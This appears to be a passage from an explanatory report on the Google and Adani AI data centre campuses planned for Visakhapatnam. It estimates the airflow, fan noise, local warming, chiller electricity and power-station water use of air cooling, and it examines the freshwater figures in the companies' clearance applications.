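Heatwaves on this coast often come with dry wind from inland, which raises the dry-bulb temperature much more than the wet-bulb. The rise from 36°C to 42°C in the table would barely affect a cooling tower, but it would make a dry cooler's liquid 6°C warmer. Air cooling therefore performs worst, both in absolute terms and compared with evaporation, on the days when the city's households also want the most electricity.

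India's weather service declares a heatwave on the coast only if the temperature reaches at least 37°C, which is also the limit for a 45°C loop in the calculation above. In a 42°C heatwave, the operator would have to make up the 5°C difference. Running the fans at full speed would make up some of it, and chillers could do the rest if the operator had installed enough of them, though they may be needed only a few days a year. Otherwise, the liquid would have to run warmer than planned, or the computers would have to do less work until evening.

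The air entering the coils would also be hotter than the weather forecast suggests. On a roof or in a yard with thousands of fans, some of the hot exhaust returns to neighbouring intakes. If a tenth of the incoming air is exhaust and each pass adds 12°C, the intake air settles about 1.3°C above the surrounding air. Engineers can limit this with taller discharge stacks and wider spacing, which is one reason an air-cooled campus needs a lot of outdoor space.

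### Eighty-three tonnes of air a second

Whatever the mix of chillers and dry coolers, nearly all the heat ends up in the air that the fans blow out. The amount of air follows from its specific heat, about 1.006 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. For one gigawatt of heat and a 12°C rise:

Airflow = 1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.006 × 12) ≈ 83,000 kg a second

For each gigawatt, the fans would move 83 tonnes of air every second. At Vizag's summer temperatures, that is about 73,000 cubic metres, enough to fill about 29 Olympic swimming pools.

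A 12°C rise is realistic. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the exhaust measured at air-cooled data centres in Arizona was 14 to 25°F (about 8 to 14°C) hotter than the surrounding air. That range would put the airflow at 71 to 128 tonnes a second. For a gigawatt of computing at a PUE of 1.3, the fans would have to move up to 108 tonnes a second with a 12°C rise.

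A cooling tower needs much less air than dry coils because each kilogram of air carries away heat in water vapour as well as by getting warmer. If the air enters at 36°C with a wet-bulb temperature of 28°C and leaves saturated at the same 36°C, about 22 tonnes of air a second would remove a gigawatt of heat. Google and Adani chose dry coils, which avoid the water use but need perhaps four times as much air, all of which leaves hot.

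### Fan speed, power and noise

Under the ideal fan laws, airflow rises in proportion to speed while power rises with its cube. A fan at half speed moves half the air and uses an eighth of the power. Two fans at half speed therefore move as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power. Zhang and colleagues used a less steep relationship in their model, based on measurements from real installations, in which halving the airflow cuts power to about 35 per cent. Two fans at half airflow would then use about 70 per cent of the power of one at full airflow.

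Slow fans are quieter as well. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, a review of the public evidence, give a rule from cooling-tower engineering for the sound power of a propeller fan, meaning the total noise it puts out at any distance:

Sound power ≈ 95 + 10 × log₁₀(fan horsepower), in decibels

Each halving of fan power lowers the calculated noise level by 3 decibels (dB). A fan at half speed uses an eighth of the power, so it would be 9 dB quieter. Doubling the number of fans to restore the airflow adds back 3 dB, so the net reduction is 6 dB. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists running cooling equipment below its maximum fan speed as a way to reduce noise. To do this, the operator has to buy more fans and coils than the heat requires. Much of the noise reduction is lost in a heatwave,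 when all the fans speed up.

Fans also hum at a definite pitch, because each blade makes a pulse of pressure as it passes a fixed point. The frequency in hertz is the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. Consultants who analysed a broadcast recording of a data centre in North Dakota found a strong tone at 118 Hz, which matches a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute. Large transformers also hum, at about 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid like India's.

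Low tones travel further than high ones, and they bend around barriers and pass through walls more easily. The usual noise measure, dB(A), gives them little weight because it is based on the ear's sensitivity to quiet sounds, so a data centre can meet a dB(A) limit and still keep people awake. Slowing the fans reduces the noise but also lowers its pitch, which makes barriers less effective against the noise that remains.

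### What people have measured near data centres

Bray and Dominici searched scientific databases, court records, planning files and news archives for noise readings at named data centres. They found no peer-reviewed study of any of these sites that used calibrated instruments and published spectra. Most of the American readings come from officials, journalists and residents with their own meters.

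| Data centre | Reported noise | Origin of the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, beside the Great Oak estate, Virginia | Up to 65 dB(A) at night, with tones at 70–140 Hz | Mostly residents' meters |
| CyrusOne, Chandler, Arizona | About 45–50 dB nearby, with a tone at 630–1,000 Hz | City official and press |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51–53 dB(A) at a home's boundary, with gas turbines running on site | County supervisor |
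| Microsoft, Kemps Creek, Australia | 59 dB(A) at the outer louvre of an air-handling unit | Consultants with calibrated meters |

*All from Bray and Dominici. Distances and methods differ too much for the figures to rank the sites.*

The most useful evidence on what better fans can do comes from the Amazon case, where the company replaced fans at a cost that residents put at about $30 million. Noise readings fell by around 10 dB(A), from 58–65 to 48–55, which people generally hear as a halving of loudness. But low tones remained, mainly at 70 to 130 Hz, and the lower readings would still exceed India's night-time standard of 45 dB(A) for residential areas. Fitting quiet fans from the start should be cheaper and more effective than replacing loud ones, though this one retrofit suggests that quiet fans alone may not be enough.

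Bray and Dominici think the type of cooling probably affects a site's noise more than any other design choice. They estimate a difference of 15 to 30 dB between the noisiest air-cooled equipment and designs that remove or greatly shrink the main fan arrays. They based this on figures for individual machines, and nobody has compared whole sites. Liquid-cooled chips would not necessarily make the Vizag sites quiet, because liquid cooling reduces or removes the fans in the servers, while neighbours hear the fans outdoors, and dry coolers need many of those.

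The evidence is biased towards noisy sites, since data centres tend to enter the public record when somebody complains. It also contains almost nothing on Google. Bray and Dominici found no set of direct measurements at Google sites comparable even to the Amazon readings, so there is no track record to judge Google's promise of quiet in Vizag by.

### How far the warm air reaches

The best measurements of warming around data centres come from the Phoenix area of Arizona. David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University fixed fast, accurate temperature sensors to cars and drove them around four data centres between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, and mainly used air-based cooling. The researchers used several cars to compare air temperatures upwind and downwind at the same time, and portable weather stations to record the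 wind.

Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard* reports that the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and 2.2°C warmer at most. The effect was detectable up to about 500 metres from the boundary. This is good evidence that exhaust can warm a neighbourhood, although it covers only four sites in one desert city. The comparison also does not fully separate the effect of the exhaust from that of the sites' warm roofs and car parks, because the same wind blows over them.

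Researchers led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge claimed a much larger effect. They used NASA satellite data from 2004 to 2024 to compare land temperatures before and after data centres opened. They reported an average rise of 2°C and a maximum of about 9°C, with effects up to 10 kilometres away and as many as 343 million people affected, according to Fortune (2026). The study had not been peer reviewed when Fortune reported on it.

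The study has serious problems. The satellites measured the temperature of the ground and roofs, not of the air. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues that such measurements are a poor guide to dangerous heat in cities, because the heat people feel outdoors depends on air temperature, humidity, wind and radiation. Masley, who writes a blog on AI and the environment, argues that the study mostly measured the heat of new buildings and paving. If these are 20°C hotter than grass, about six acres of them within one satellite pixel of 500 by 500 metres would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2°C, whatever the buildings were used for.

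The data centres in the study were also too small to produce so much warming. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, says most were around 10 to 20 MW. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which sells services to the data centre industry, but Masley's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. The heat from a 100 MW site, spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, comes to 12.5 watts per square metre. Even if all of it went into the ground, it would not quite sustain the 1.5°C rise the study reported at that distance. Masley assumes that 2 to 5 per cent would reach the ground, enough for a rise of 0.02 to 0.05°C.

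The satellite results show an abrupt temperature jump when the data centres opened, which remains unexplained. Roofs and car parks would normally appear earlier, and operators usually fill a building with servers over months, so neither construction nor waste heat explains a sudden jump well. Masley first attributed it to late roofing and paving, but dropped the roofing explanation after readers who knew more about architecture objected.

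A later study of 12 data centres near Tokyo also found evidence against the waste-heat explanation. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), an announcement from the journal's publisher, reports that the study compared the data centres with control sites using 13 years of satellite images. The ground became 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler by day after a data centre opened, because the roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. Waste heat warmed the surface only minimally at night. Warming on the scale of the Cambridge claim would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release, according to the study's calculations.

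The Tokyo result partly contradicts Masley and Judge, who expect new buildings to be hotter than the land they replace. Roof colour and materials could explain the difference. The Tokyo result is consistent with the Phoenix measurements, because a reflective roof can lower the ground temperature while the exhaust warms the air a few hundred metres downwind.

Public complaints also do not show how much heat data centres add. People in Slough, a data centre hub near London, reported temperatures above 36°C in June 2026, and researchers told CBS News, for *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026), that residents were probably feeling heat from the data centres. But the reports came during a heatwave, which would have raised temperatures with or without the data centres.

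### Warming from a gigawatt campus

All these sites are much smaller than the planned campuses. If Tarluvada and Rambilli drew the full 1,626 MW in the companies' applications, they would release about 910 watts of heat per square metre of land. Strong midday sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre for only a few hours, but the data centres would also run all night.

The arguments against the satellite study are weaker for a gigawatt data centre. Masley's own method gives 0.2 to 0.5°C of surface warming within 1.6 kilometres, ten times the result for 100 MW. This is still well below 2°C, but it is no longer negligible.

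The Tarluvada site covers about one square kilometre. If a wind of 3 metres a second blows across a strip one kilometre wide, and a gigawatt of heat mixes evenly into the lowest 200 metres of air, the air would warm by about 1.5°C. If the heat stayed in the lowest 100 metres, the air would warm by 2.9°C. A stronger wind would reduce the warming, and hot exhaust tends to rise, which would carry some of the heat above people on the ground. By this rough estimate, the air close to the site would warm by a degree or two, and perhaps more on calm nights. This is in line with Phoenix, allowing for the greater size of the site.

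Even one extra degree matters in Vizag, where humid heat already makes it hard for people to cool down by sweating. The effect should fade with distance, and Tarluvada is about 30 kilometres from the city. The Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site is smaller, at 512 MW, but it lies on the edge of Vizag. A computer model of the airflow, using local wind records and the real layout of the fans, would be much more accurate than any of these calculations. Judge says planning authorities often require such simulations.

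### Neighbours, wildlife and Google's promises

Concern about noise in Vizag extends to animals as well as people. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that a court petition against the project cites noise and the site's closeness to the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, 860 metres away. In Thane, where Amazon is building, residents have objected to noise from the equipment and heat from the cooling systems.

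Whether 860 metres is far enough depends on how loud the fans are. If the fans at a 512 MW site drew 1.5 per cent of the heat they removed, their total power would be about 10,000 horsepower. The A-weighted form of Bray and Dominici's rule then gives a combined sound power of about 126 dB(A), which would fall to roughly 60 dB(A) at 860 metres over open ground. This is an upper estimate, because it leaves out barriers, hills, vegetation and absorption by air and ground, and assumes the fans are no quieter than the cooling-tower fans on which the old rule was based. Nobody has tested the rule on data centres of this kind, but the result is high enough that distance alone cannot rule out a problem. The review covers only effects on people, so it does not show how the sanctuary's animals would respond.

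Google says the design addresses noise. Smith told the Hindustan Times that the company's acoustic assessment had informed its decision to invest in "sound-dampening fans in buildings", along with setbacks from the boundary and planted buffers (the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has the extract). Smith also listed noise barriers, but as a safeguard during construction, so they may not remain once the data centres open.

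These measures are all sensible, but quiet fans matter most, provided that Smith's phrase "in buildings" includes the fans on the outdoor coils. Setbacks help with both noise and warm air, and the Phoenix results suggest that 500 metres would make a real difference at sites of up to 169 MW. Planting does little against a low hum, although Sailor's team suggests that green belts could reduce the warming. Smith's statement gives no decibel limit or setback distance and does not mention warm air. To check the promise of a "quiet, unobtrusive neighbour", residents would need Google to publish the acoustic assessment and someone to record the noise at the nearest homes, including low frequencies, before the fans start.

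## The extra electricity and the water used to generate it

Most of the extra electricity for air cooling goes to compressors, which work harder when a chiller releases its heat to hot air than when it uses a cooling tower. Fans use a fairly small part of air cooling's total electricity. A chiller's efficiency, or coefficient of performance (COP), is the heat it moves divided by the electricity it uses. At a COP of 4, removing 4 MW of heat takes 1 MW of electricity.

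### Why hot air makes compressors work harder

Thermodynamics sets an upper limit on the COP of any chiller:

Ideal COP = T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

T_cold is the temperature at which the refrigerant boils and takes in heat, and T_hot is the temperature at which it condenses and gives heat up, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The limit comes from the rule that total entropy cannot fall. Taking heat Q from the cold side removes entropy of Q ÷ T_cold. The hot side receives Q plus the compressor's work W, so it gains (Q + W) ÷ T_hot, which has to be at least as large. Rearranging gives a minimum for the work:

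W ≥ Q × (T_hot − T_cold) ÷ T_cold

The compressor's minimum work is therefore proportional to the gap between the two temperatures, which engineers call the lift. A cooling tower reduces the lift because it can cool water to near the wet-bulb temperature.

| Where the chiller releases its heat | Refrigerant condenses at | Lift | Ideal COP | Minimum electricity for 1 GW of heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
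| Dry coils, air at 36°C | 50°C | 35°C | 8.2 | 121 MW |
| Dry coils, heatwave at 42°C | 56°C | 41°C | 7.0 | 142 MW |
| Cooling tower, humid coast (wet-bulb 28°C) | 40°C | 25°C | 11.5 | 87 MW |
| Cooling tower, desert (wet-bulb 21°C) | 33°C | 18°C | 16.0 | 62 MW |

*Calculated for refrigerant that boils at 15°C and condenses 14°C above the dry-bulb temperature in dry coils, or 12°C above the wet-bulb temperature with a tower. These gaps are illustrative.*

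Doing without a cooling tower raises the minimum work needed for cooling by 40 per cent on a 36°C afternoon in Visakhapatnam, and would more than double it in a desert at 42°C.

Real chillers often reach about half of the ideal COP because of friction, motor losses and pressure drops. On an ordinary hot day in Vizag, a COP of 3.5 with dry coils would be 43 per cent of the limit, and a COP of 5.5 with a tower would be 48 per cent, so these are reasonable round numbers for a worked example.

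### Ratings, simulations and one long trial

Air-cooled chillers on the Indian market have had somewhat lower ratings. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Accelerating Energy Efficiency in Indian Data Centers* lists vendor figures of 3.0 to 3.3 at full load, compared with minimums of 2.8 to 3.2 in India's building energy code. The same machines have part-load ratings of 4.2 to 4.9, which give more weight to cooler weather and lighter loads. A new gigawatt campus could probably do better, because these machines are small, at up to about 530 kW of cooling each, and standard ratings assume colder water than most AI racks need.

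The closest evidence for water-cooled plants in a hot, humid climate is a simulation of a 2.1 MW data centre in Tampa, Florida, in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026). In the first design, a chiller with a rated COP of 5.5 and a cooling tower supplied water at 12°C and together drew 260 to 386 kW over several summer days. In the second, a dry cooler supplied water at 45°C, and its fans drew 8.6 to 17 kW. Dividing the heat removed by the electricity used gives a COP of roughly 5 to 6 for the first design and over 100 for the second.

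Most of that difference comes from the water's temperature rather than the choice between evaporation and dry coils. According to Ko and colleagues, the dry cooler could not have kept the water even as cool as 32°C in a Tampa summer.

The year-long comparison is more useful for Vizag because it includes a system close to the hybrid design that seems most likely for the campuses. In that system, a liquid loop carried 80 per cent of the chips' heat to a dry cooler, and a small air-cooled chiller handled the heat left in the room. The system had an annual PUE of 1.25 and used no water on site, compared with a PUE of 1.43 and 3.45 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for a conventional data centre with air-cooled racks, chillers and cooling towers.

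Total electricity use fell by 37.9 per cent, much more than the change in PUE suggests. Over half of the saving came from removing the servers' own fans, whose electricity counts as computing in PUE. The researchers checked their model's water temperatures against a second model, but did not check the electricity use they modelled for the chillers and fans, so the power figures are less certain than the temperatures.

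Zhang and colleagues compared dry and evaporative cooling at the same liquid temperatures, which isolates the effect of evaporation better. Across 589 combinations of climate and liquid temperature, PUE ranged from 1.071 to 1.191 with dry cooling and from 1.074 to 1.182 with evaporation. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6 per cent of the combinations. The evaporative systems in the model ran their spray pumps all the time, while the dry coolers' fans could slow down and use very little power.

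That percentage is not the probability for a hot city, because many of the combinations pair warm liquid with a cool climate. PUE also does not show the extra power that chips draw when their coolant is warmer. For evaporative systems in Hong Kong, which is also hot and humid, total electricity use was lowest with liquid at 31°C, although the PUE kept improving at higher temperatures. A data centre in Vizag with a 45°C loop could likewise have an excellent PUE without minimising its electricity use.

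The case against air cooling looks strongest when compressors provide all the cooling. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) models a hypothetical Michigan data centre with 200 MW of computing. Replacing its water-cooled chillers with air-cooled ones raised annual electricity use by 32 per cent, from 3.08 to 4.06 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). These totals imply PUEs of about 1.76 and 2.32. The researchers deliberately used the worst values in the published range for mid-size data centres, so 32 per cent is better read as a ceiling than a forecast for a new campus.

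A model of data centres in Phoenix, Arizona, gave the same ranking. *Energy and water dynamics in data center cooling* (Karimi, Shinh and colleagues, 2025) estimated energy and water use for every hour of the year and found that air-cooled chillers used the most energy of the three systems it compared. Bringing in outdoor air when it was cool enough cut that energy by about 22 per cent, but Vizag has few hours that cool.

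All of these are ratings or simulations. Field results are rarer, but *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which added a dry cooler to an evaporative system. On-site water use fell from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour, with no loss of energy performance. The laboratory is in Colorado, and a hybrid system like this might not work as well in Vizag, where the air is much warmer.

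### One gigawatt of heat

At a COP of 3.5, chillers would need 1,000 ÷ 3.5 = 286 MW of electricity to remove a gigawatt of heat. At a COP of 5.5, they would need 182 MW. The difference is 104 MW, or about 0.9 TWh over a year of continuous running. The table repeats this calculation with the Indian ratings, for a heatwave and for a hybrid design.

| Design | With dry coils | With cooling towers | Extra for dry coils |
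| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chillers remove all the heat, at COPs of 3.5 and 5.5 | 286 MW | 182 MW | 104 MW |
| The same, with Indian ratings of 3.0–3.3 for dry coils | 303–333 MW | 182 MW | 121–152 MW |
| The first design in a 42°C heatwave | 335 MW | 182 MW | 153 MW |
| Chillers remove 20% of the heat, and dry coolers or towers the rest | 69 MW | 48 MW | 21 MW |

*Calculated for 1 GW of heat. The heatwave row lowers the dry-coil COP in line with the ideal limit. The last row assumes that outdoor fans and pumps use 1.5 per cent of the heat they remove. Indoor pumps and fans are left out.*

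The gap in electricity use is four-fifths smaller in the hybrid design because compressors handle only a fifth of the heat. The hybrid with dry coils also uses far less electricity than an evaporative plant that runs chillers for everything. If Google builds warm loops for its chips in Vizag, air cooling could therefore use little extra electricity over a year, perhaps 2 per cent of the computing load. If it uses chillers throughout, the extra would be about 10 per cent.

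Whether Google gets the smaller penalty depends on whether its campuses have separate warm and cool water loops, which it has not disclosed. Weller and Nichols (2026) write in *Sustainable Data Centers* that one loop commonly cools both the liquid-cooled chips and the air in the server rooms. Their model of Texan data centres sets this loop at 24°C, which is cool enough for the rooms. At that temperature, compressors in Vizag would run nearly all year, so the campuses need separate loops to get most of the benefit.

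Even with separate loops, peak demand would be well above the average. In a 42°C heatwave, chillers might have to provide the last 5°C of cooling for the warm loop. If the liquid warms by 10°C in the servers, as in Weller and Nichols' model, that is half of the loop's heat, or 400 MW. The chillers would work across a small temperature difference, so they might need only another 55 MW of electricity, although ordinary chillers are not designed for such warm water. Including the room chillers' own losses, the extra power demand compared with an evaporative design would grow from about 21 MW to 85 MW on those afternoons.

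Operators have to size transformers, cables and backup generators for such days. Ben Townsend, Google's global head of data centre sustainability, said this was a large part of why the company expected to keep using water in most of its data centres, where the local watershed allowed it, according to Latitude Media's *Where does the AI boom leave Google's data center cooling strategy*. Google has accepted the cost of building for the peak in Vizag. Alexander Smith told AFP that the company "fully funds" the power infrastructure upgrades its data centres require, The New Indian Express reported.

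### Water at the power station

Most large power stations boil water to drive a turbine and then condense the steam, often with cooling towers. Generating the extra electricity for air cooling can therefore consume water away from the data centre. Researchers call this off-site or indirect water use.

Indian limits on water use by coal plants can be used to estimate how much water they need. Power Line's *Water Stress* (2026), from an Indian power-industry magazine, gives a limit of 3.5 cubic metres per megawatt-hour (3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour) for older freshwater plants with cooling towers and 3 for those installed from 2017.

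Many plants exceed the limits. The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research and advocacy group in Delhi, surveyed 132 coal plants that make up about three-quarters of India's coal-fired capacity. CSE's *Water Inefficient Power* reports that 55 complied with the limits, 54 did not, and 23 used seawater and were exempt. Three litres per kilowatt-hour is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-run freshwater plant but too low for many others.

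Power stations, like data centres, can save water by using air cooling. Down To Earth reported that cooling towers account for 80 per cent of a coal plant's water use, and that replacing them with air-cooled condensers can cut the total to 0.45–0.65 litres per kilowatt-hour. A plant cooled by seawater should need a similarly small amount of freshwater. If it saves the whole 80 per cent, it would still need about 0.6 to 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour for its boilers, ash handling and other uses.

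Solar panels need water mainly for washing. Power Line's *Conservation Efforts* (2023) gives a figure of 6,000 litres a month for each megawatt of panels, which is about 0.04 litres per kilowatt-hour if the panels average 22 per cent of their full output. Alston and colleagues use a higher American figure for solar, 26 US gallons per megawatt-hour (about 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour), and a figure of zero for onshore wind.

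| Source of electricity | Freshwater, litres per kWh | For an extra 100 MW | For 1,626 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal, freshwater cooling towers at the legal limits | 3.0–3.5 | 7.2–8.4 MLD | 117–137 MLD |
| Coal, seawater cooling (inferred) | 0.6–0.7 | 1.4–1.7 MLD | 23–27 MLD |
| Coal, air-cooled condensers | 0.45–0.65 | 1.1–1.6 MLD | 18–25 MLD |
| Solar panels | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 MLD | 1.6–3.8 MLD |
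| Onshore wind | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

*Calculated for continuous demand, without losses in transmission. The last column is the stated grid demand of Tarluvada and Rambilli.*

Generating an extra 100 MW from coal would consume about 7 MLD of water. Removing a gigawatt of heat with cooling towers would use about 44 MLD on site, so air cooling saves roughly five-sixths of the water in this example. The saving would disappear only if power stations consumed about 18 litres for each extra kilowatt-hour, five or six times the Indian limits. Generating the extra 21 MW for the hybrid design would use about 1.5 MLD off site.

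Alston and colleagues reached a similar conclusion even though their air-cooled data centre was very inefficient. It saved 6.24 million cubic metres of water a year on site and added 1.43 million at power stations, so total consumption fell by 44 per cent. Karimi and colleagues found that air-cooled chillers in Phoenix used the most "source water", but they list this separately from on-site water and apparently mean only the water used in power generation. Air-cooled chillers would use the most of this water in Michigan too.

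The water used to generate the extra electricity depends on which power station supplies it. Alston and colleagues criticise the usual method of multiplying a data centre's demand by the grid's average water use, because solar and wind farms usually run at full output whether or not a new data centre opens. Other generators have to meet the added demand. In Michigan, the water used per added kilowatt-hour varied by about half between months as those generators changed. Coal provides most of India's electricity, especially after dark, so a coal figure is a reasonable starting point for the extra 100 MW unless Google adds clean supply to match it.

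Hydropower makes such estimates much less certain. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and analysts disagree about how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. Masanet shows that the figure for the United States can fall from 84 litres per kilowatt-hour to 4.32 if the analyst subtracts the evaporation that happened before the dam was built and divides the rest among electricity, irrigation and other uses. Alston and colleagues use zero, because a reservoir loses about as much water whether or not its turbines serve one more customer. Zero seems right for estimating the effect of a new data centre, unless someone builds a new reservoir to supply it.

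Confusing withdrawal with consumption can also inflate the result. Power stations with once-through cooling can withdraw 70 to 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to Down To Earth's *As water stress deepens, India asks thermal power plants to account*. At that rate, generating an extra 100 MW would withdraw 168 to 480 MLD. Counting all of that as consumption would make air cooling look very wasteful, although nearly all of the water would return to the river.

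The remaining off-site water would probably not come from Vizag's reservoirs, since the power stations may lie in other river basins. This would help the city but could harm other places that are also short of water. CSE has documented Indian plants that shut down or cut output for lack of water, and Down To Earth notes that the problem can be worst in summer, when demand for electricity rises. Air-cooled campuses would add to that summer demand.

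### The campuses' whole electricity use

The extra electricity for air cooling is a small part of what the campuses would draw. Tarluvada and Rambilli would use 14.2 TWh a year if they constantly drew the 1,626 MW in their applications. All of India's data centres used about 0.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 2025, according to a think-tank report cited by Mongabay India. They had about 1.5 GW of capacity, so they probably drew less than these two sites would at full power.

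If all 1,626 MW came from freshwater coal plants at 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating it would consume about 117 MLD, over 260 times the freshwater that the project companies requested for the two sites. But air cooling would cause little of that consumption. At a PUE of 1.3, the sites would run about 1,250 MW of computing, so using chillers throughout would take about 130 MW more than using cooling towers, which accounts for about 9 of the 117 MLD. The hybrid design would add about 2 MLD. The rest depends on the amount of computing and the source of its power, and Google would cause almost all of it even if it used cooling towers.

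Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, overlooked this link when he defended the data centres in the assembly in August. According to Human Rights Forum's *AP IT Minister's Defence of Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, he asked why people protested when a 1 GW thermal plant consumes nearly ten times as much water as a 1 GW data centre. A 1 GW coal plant that uses 3 litres per kilowatt-hour consumes about 72 million litres a day (MLD). The state's own estimate of 3 TMC a year for 6.5 GW of data centres comes to about 36 MLD per gigawatt, so the ratio is about two. The ratio would be far higher than ten for campuses that really use no water for cooling.

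More importantly, a 1 GW data centre needs at least 1 GW of generation. If that power comes from coal, the thermal plant's water use is part of the data centre's water footprint, so the data centre and the plant cannot be treated as alternatives. Human Rights Forum calls the comparison between them a "false equivalence" because it ignores electricity, land and other effects. This objection is sound, and the data centre's dependence on power stations strengthens it.

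### Clean power by the year and by the hour

Solar and wind power could eliminate most of the off-site water use, as well as the carbon emissions. The state government says data centre operators will get at least 70 per cent of their electricity from clean sources. A spokesman for the Telugu Desam Party (TDP), which leads the state government, said that Google follows a 100 per cent renewable energy policy, that Adani supplies the power, and that household supply will not suffer, according to The Pioneer's *TDP urges AP people to thwart conspiracies around data centre projects* (2026).

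Google was more cautious. Smith told AFP that the company was "planning to invest in new clean energy projects" in Visakhapatnam that would go beyond what regulations require. His published answers gave no capacity, dates or percentage, so they support neither the 70 nor the 100 per cent figure.

Each of these percentages could refer to annual or hourly matching, and the statements from the state and the TDP do not specify which. Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses, regardless of the hour. Google has claimed to do this company-wide since 2017. Under hourly matching, clean sources on the same grid must meet the data centre's demand in each hour, including at night.

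Matching a load that hardly changes between day and night takes much more solar capacity than the size of the load itself. Supplying 14.2 TWh a year with solar alone would take about 7.4 GW of panels, if they average 22 per cent of full output. At about four acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, the panels would cover about 30,000 acres. This supports Gutta Rohith of the Human Rights Forum, who warned Mongabay India that local solar parks for such data centres would need thousands of acres.

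On a clear day, the panels would produce more electricity than the two campuses need for perhaps nine or ten hours, then little or none until morning. The operators could truthfully report 100 per cent renewable electricity for the year even though other generators supplied about 60 per cent of what the campuses used. If those generators were coal plants using fresh water, they would consume about 70 MLD of it to supply the campuses.

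Annual matching would still let other power stations burn less coal and evaporate less water at midday, provided that the grid could absorb the surplus electricity. But the water might be saved in a different river basin from the one where it is consumed at night, and the midday surplus would not increase the supply of electricity after sunset.

Storage would close much of the gap. Running 1,626 MW for 14 hours takes about 23 gigawatt-hours, plus extra to cover storage losses. Wind power would reduce the storage needed, but Indian winds are much stronger during the monsoon than in other seasons. Adani's original announcement included storage, but the Human Rights Forum points out that many of the proposed pumped-storage projects, which pump water uphill and release it through turbines later, are in ecologically sensitive parts of the Eastern Ghats. They also need large dams, which use land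 and water too.

If the state's figure of 70 per cent clean power held in every hour and coal plants cooled with fresh water supplied the rest, generating electricity for the two sites would still consume about 35 million litres of water a day (MLD), plus a little for washing solar panels. If the 70 per cent is an annual figure, coal could still supply most of the sites' electricity at night. "Clean" is also a broader term than "renewable" and may include nuclear power, which needs cooling water too.

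The TDP's promise that households will be unaffected is the hardest of these claims to support. It could prove true if Google and Adani add enough generation and storage to supply the campuses at all hours, and the lines to carry that power. Annual purchases of solar power would not be enough, because the campuses would still draw from the shared grid on hot evenings, when solar output has stopped and families run fans and air conditioners.

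## How much freshwater the campuses would still use

Even without evaporative cooling, the Visakhapatnam campuses would need freshwater for toilets, kitchens, gardens and maintenance. In their applications for environmental clearance, the project companies put the amount at 692 thousand litres a day (KLD) for the three sites. That is about what 5,100 city residents would use at the 135 litres per person per day that Indian planners usually allow.

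### What the companies asked for

The News Minute reported the figures for Tarluvada and Rambilli from the April clearance documents. The figures for the third site come from *Objections to the application of M/s. Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park Limited*, a letter that the civil rights group Human Rights Forum sent to the state's expert appraisal committee on 19 May 2026. The letter quotes the company's environmental management plan, which describes the project's effects and how the company will limit them.

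| | Tarluvada and Rambilli | Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freshwater (KLD) | 446 | 246 | 692 |
| Recycled water (KLD) | 55 | 61 | 116 |
| Total requirement (KLD) | 501 | 307 | 808 |
| Wastewater (KLD) | 172 | Not reported | |
| Power demand (MW) | 1,626 | 512 | 2,138 |

*Tarluvada and Rambilli from The News Minute, Adavivaram-Mudasarlova from Human Rights Forum. The last column is calculated.*

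If the sites ran at full power all day, 692 KLD would be about 0.013 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At a PUE of 1.3, that is just under 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. The median data centre in Singapore used over a hundred times as much per kilowatt-hour in 2021, but Microsoft reports 0.01 litres for its sites there. The requested amount is therefore realistic for a dry-cooled data centre in a hot, humid city.

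The freshwater figures also don't rise with power demand. Adavivaram-Mudasarlova has the smallest power demand of the three sites, but its company asked for 246 KLD of freshwater, while the other two sites need an average of 223 KLD. If the figures included much cooling water, the site would probably need less than the others. This suggests that the companies were counting water for people and gardens, but it doesn't show whether they had chosen dry cooling or had left cooling water out of the figures.

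One reason to be careful with these figures is that news reports disagree about what the clearance documents contain. Mongabay India reported that the Tarluvada clearance does not disclose any water use for the operating phase, while The News Minute found both a quantity and a source. They may have read different documents, since the management plan and the committee's minutes are separate from the clearance letter. Checking the clearance letters could settle this. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant, gives their reference numbers, which end in 2517 for Tarluvada and 2516 for Rambilli, in a complaint to the environment ministry (Sarma (2026), in *Flawed environmental clearances for Vizag Data Centre Projects must be revoked*).

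The Adavivaram figure is only what the company requested in May. The state authority cleared the project on 10 June, possibly for a different amount of water. Two days later, Human Rights Forum was still complaining, in *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova*, that the authorities had not properly disclosed the project's water requirements.

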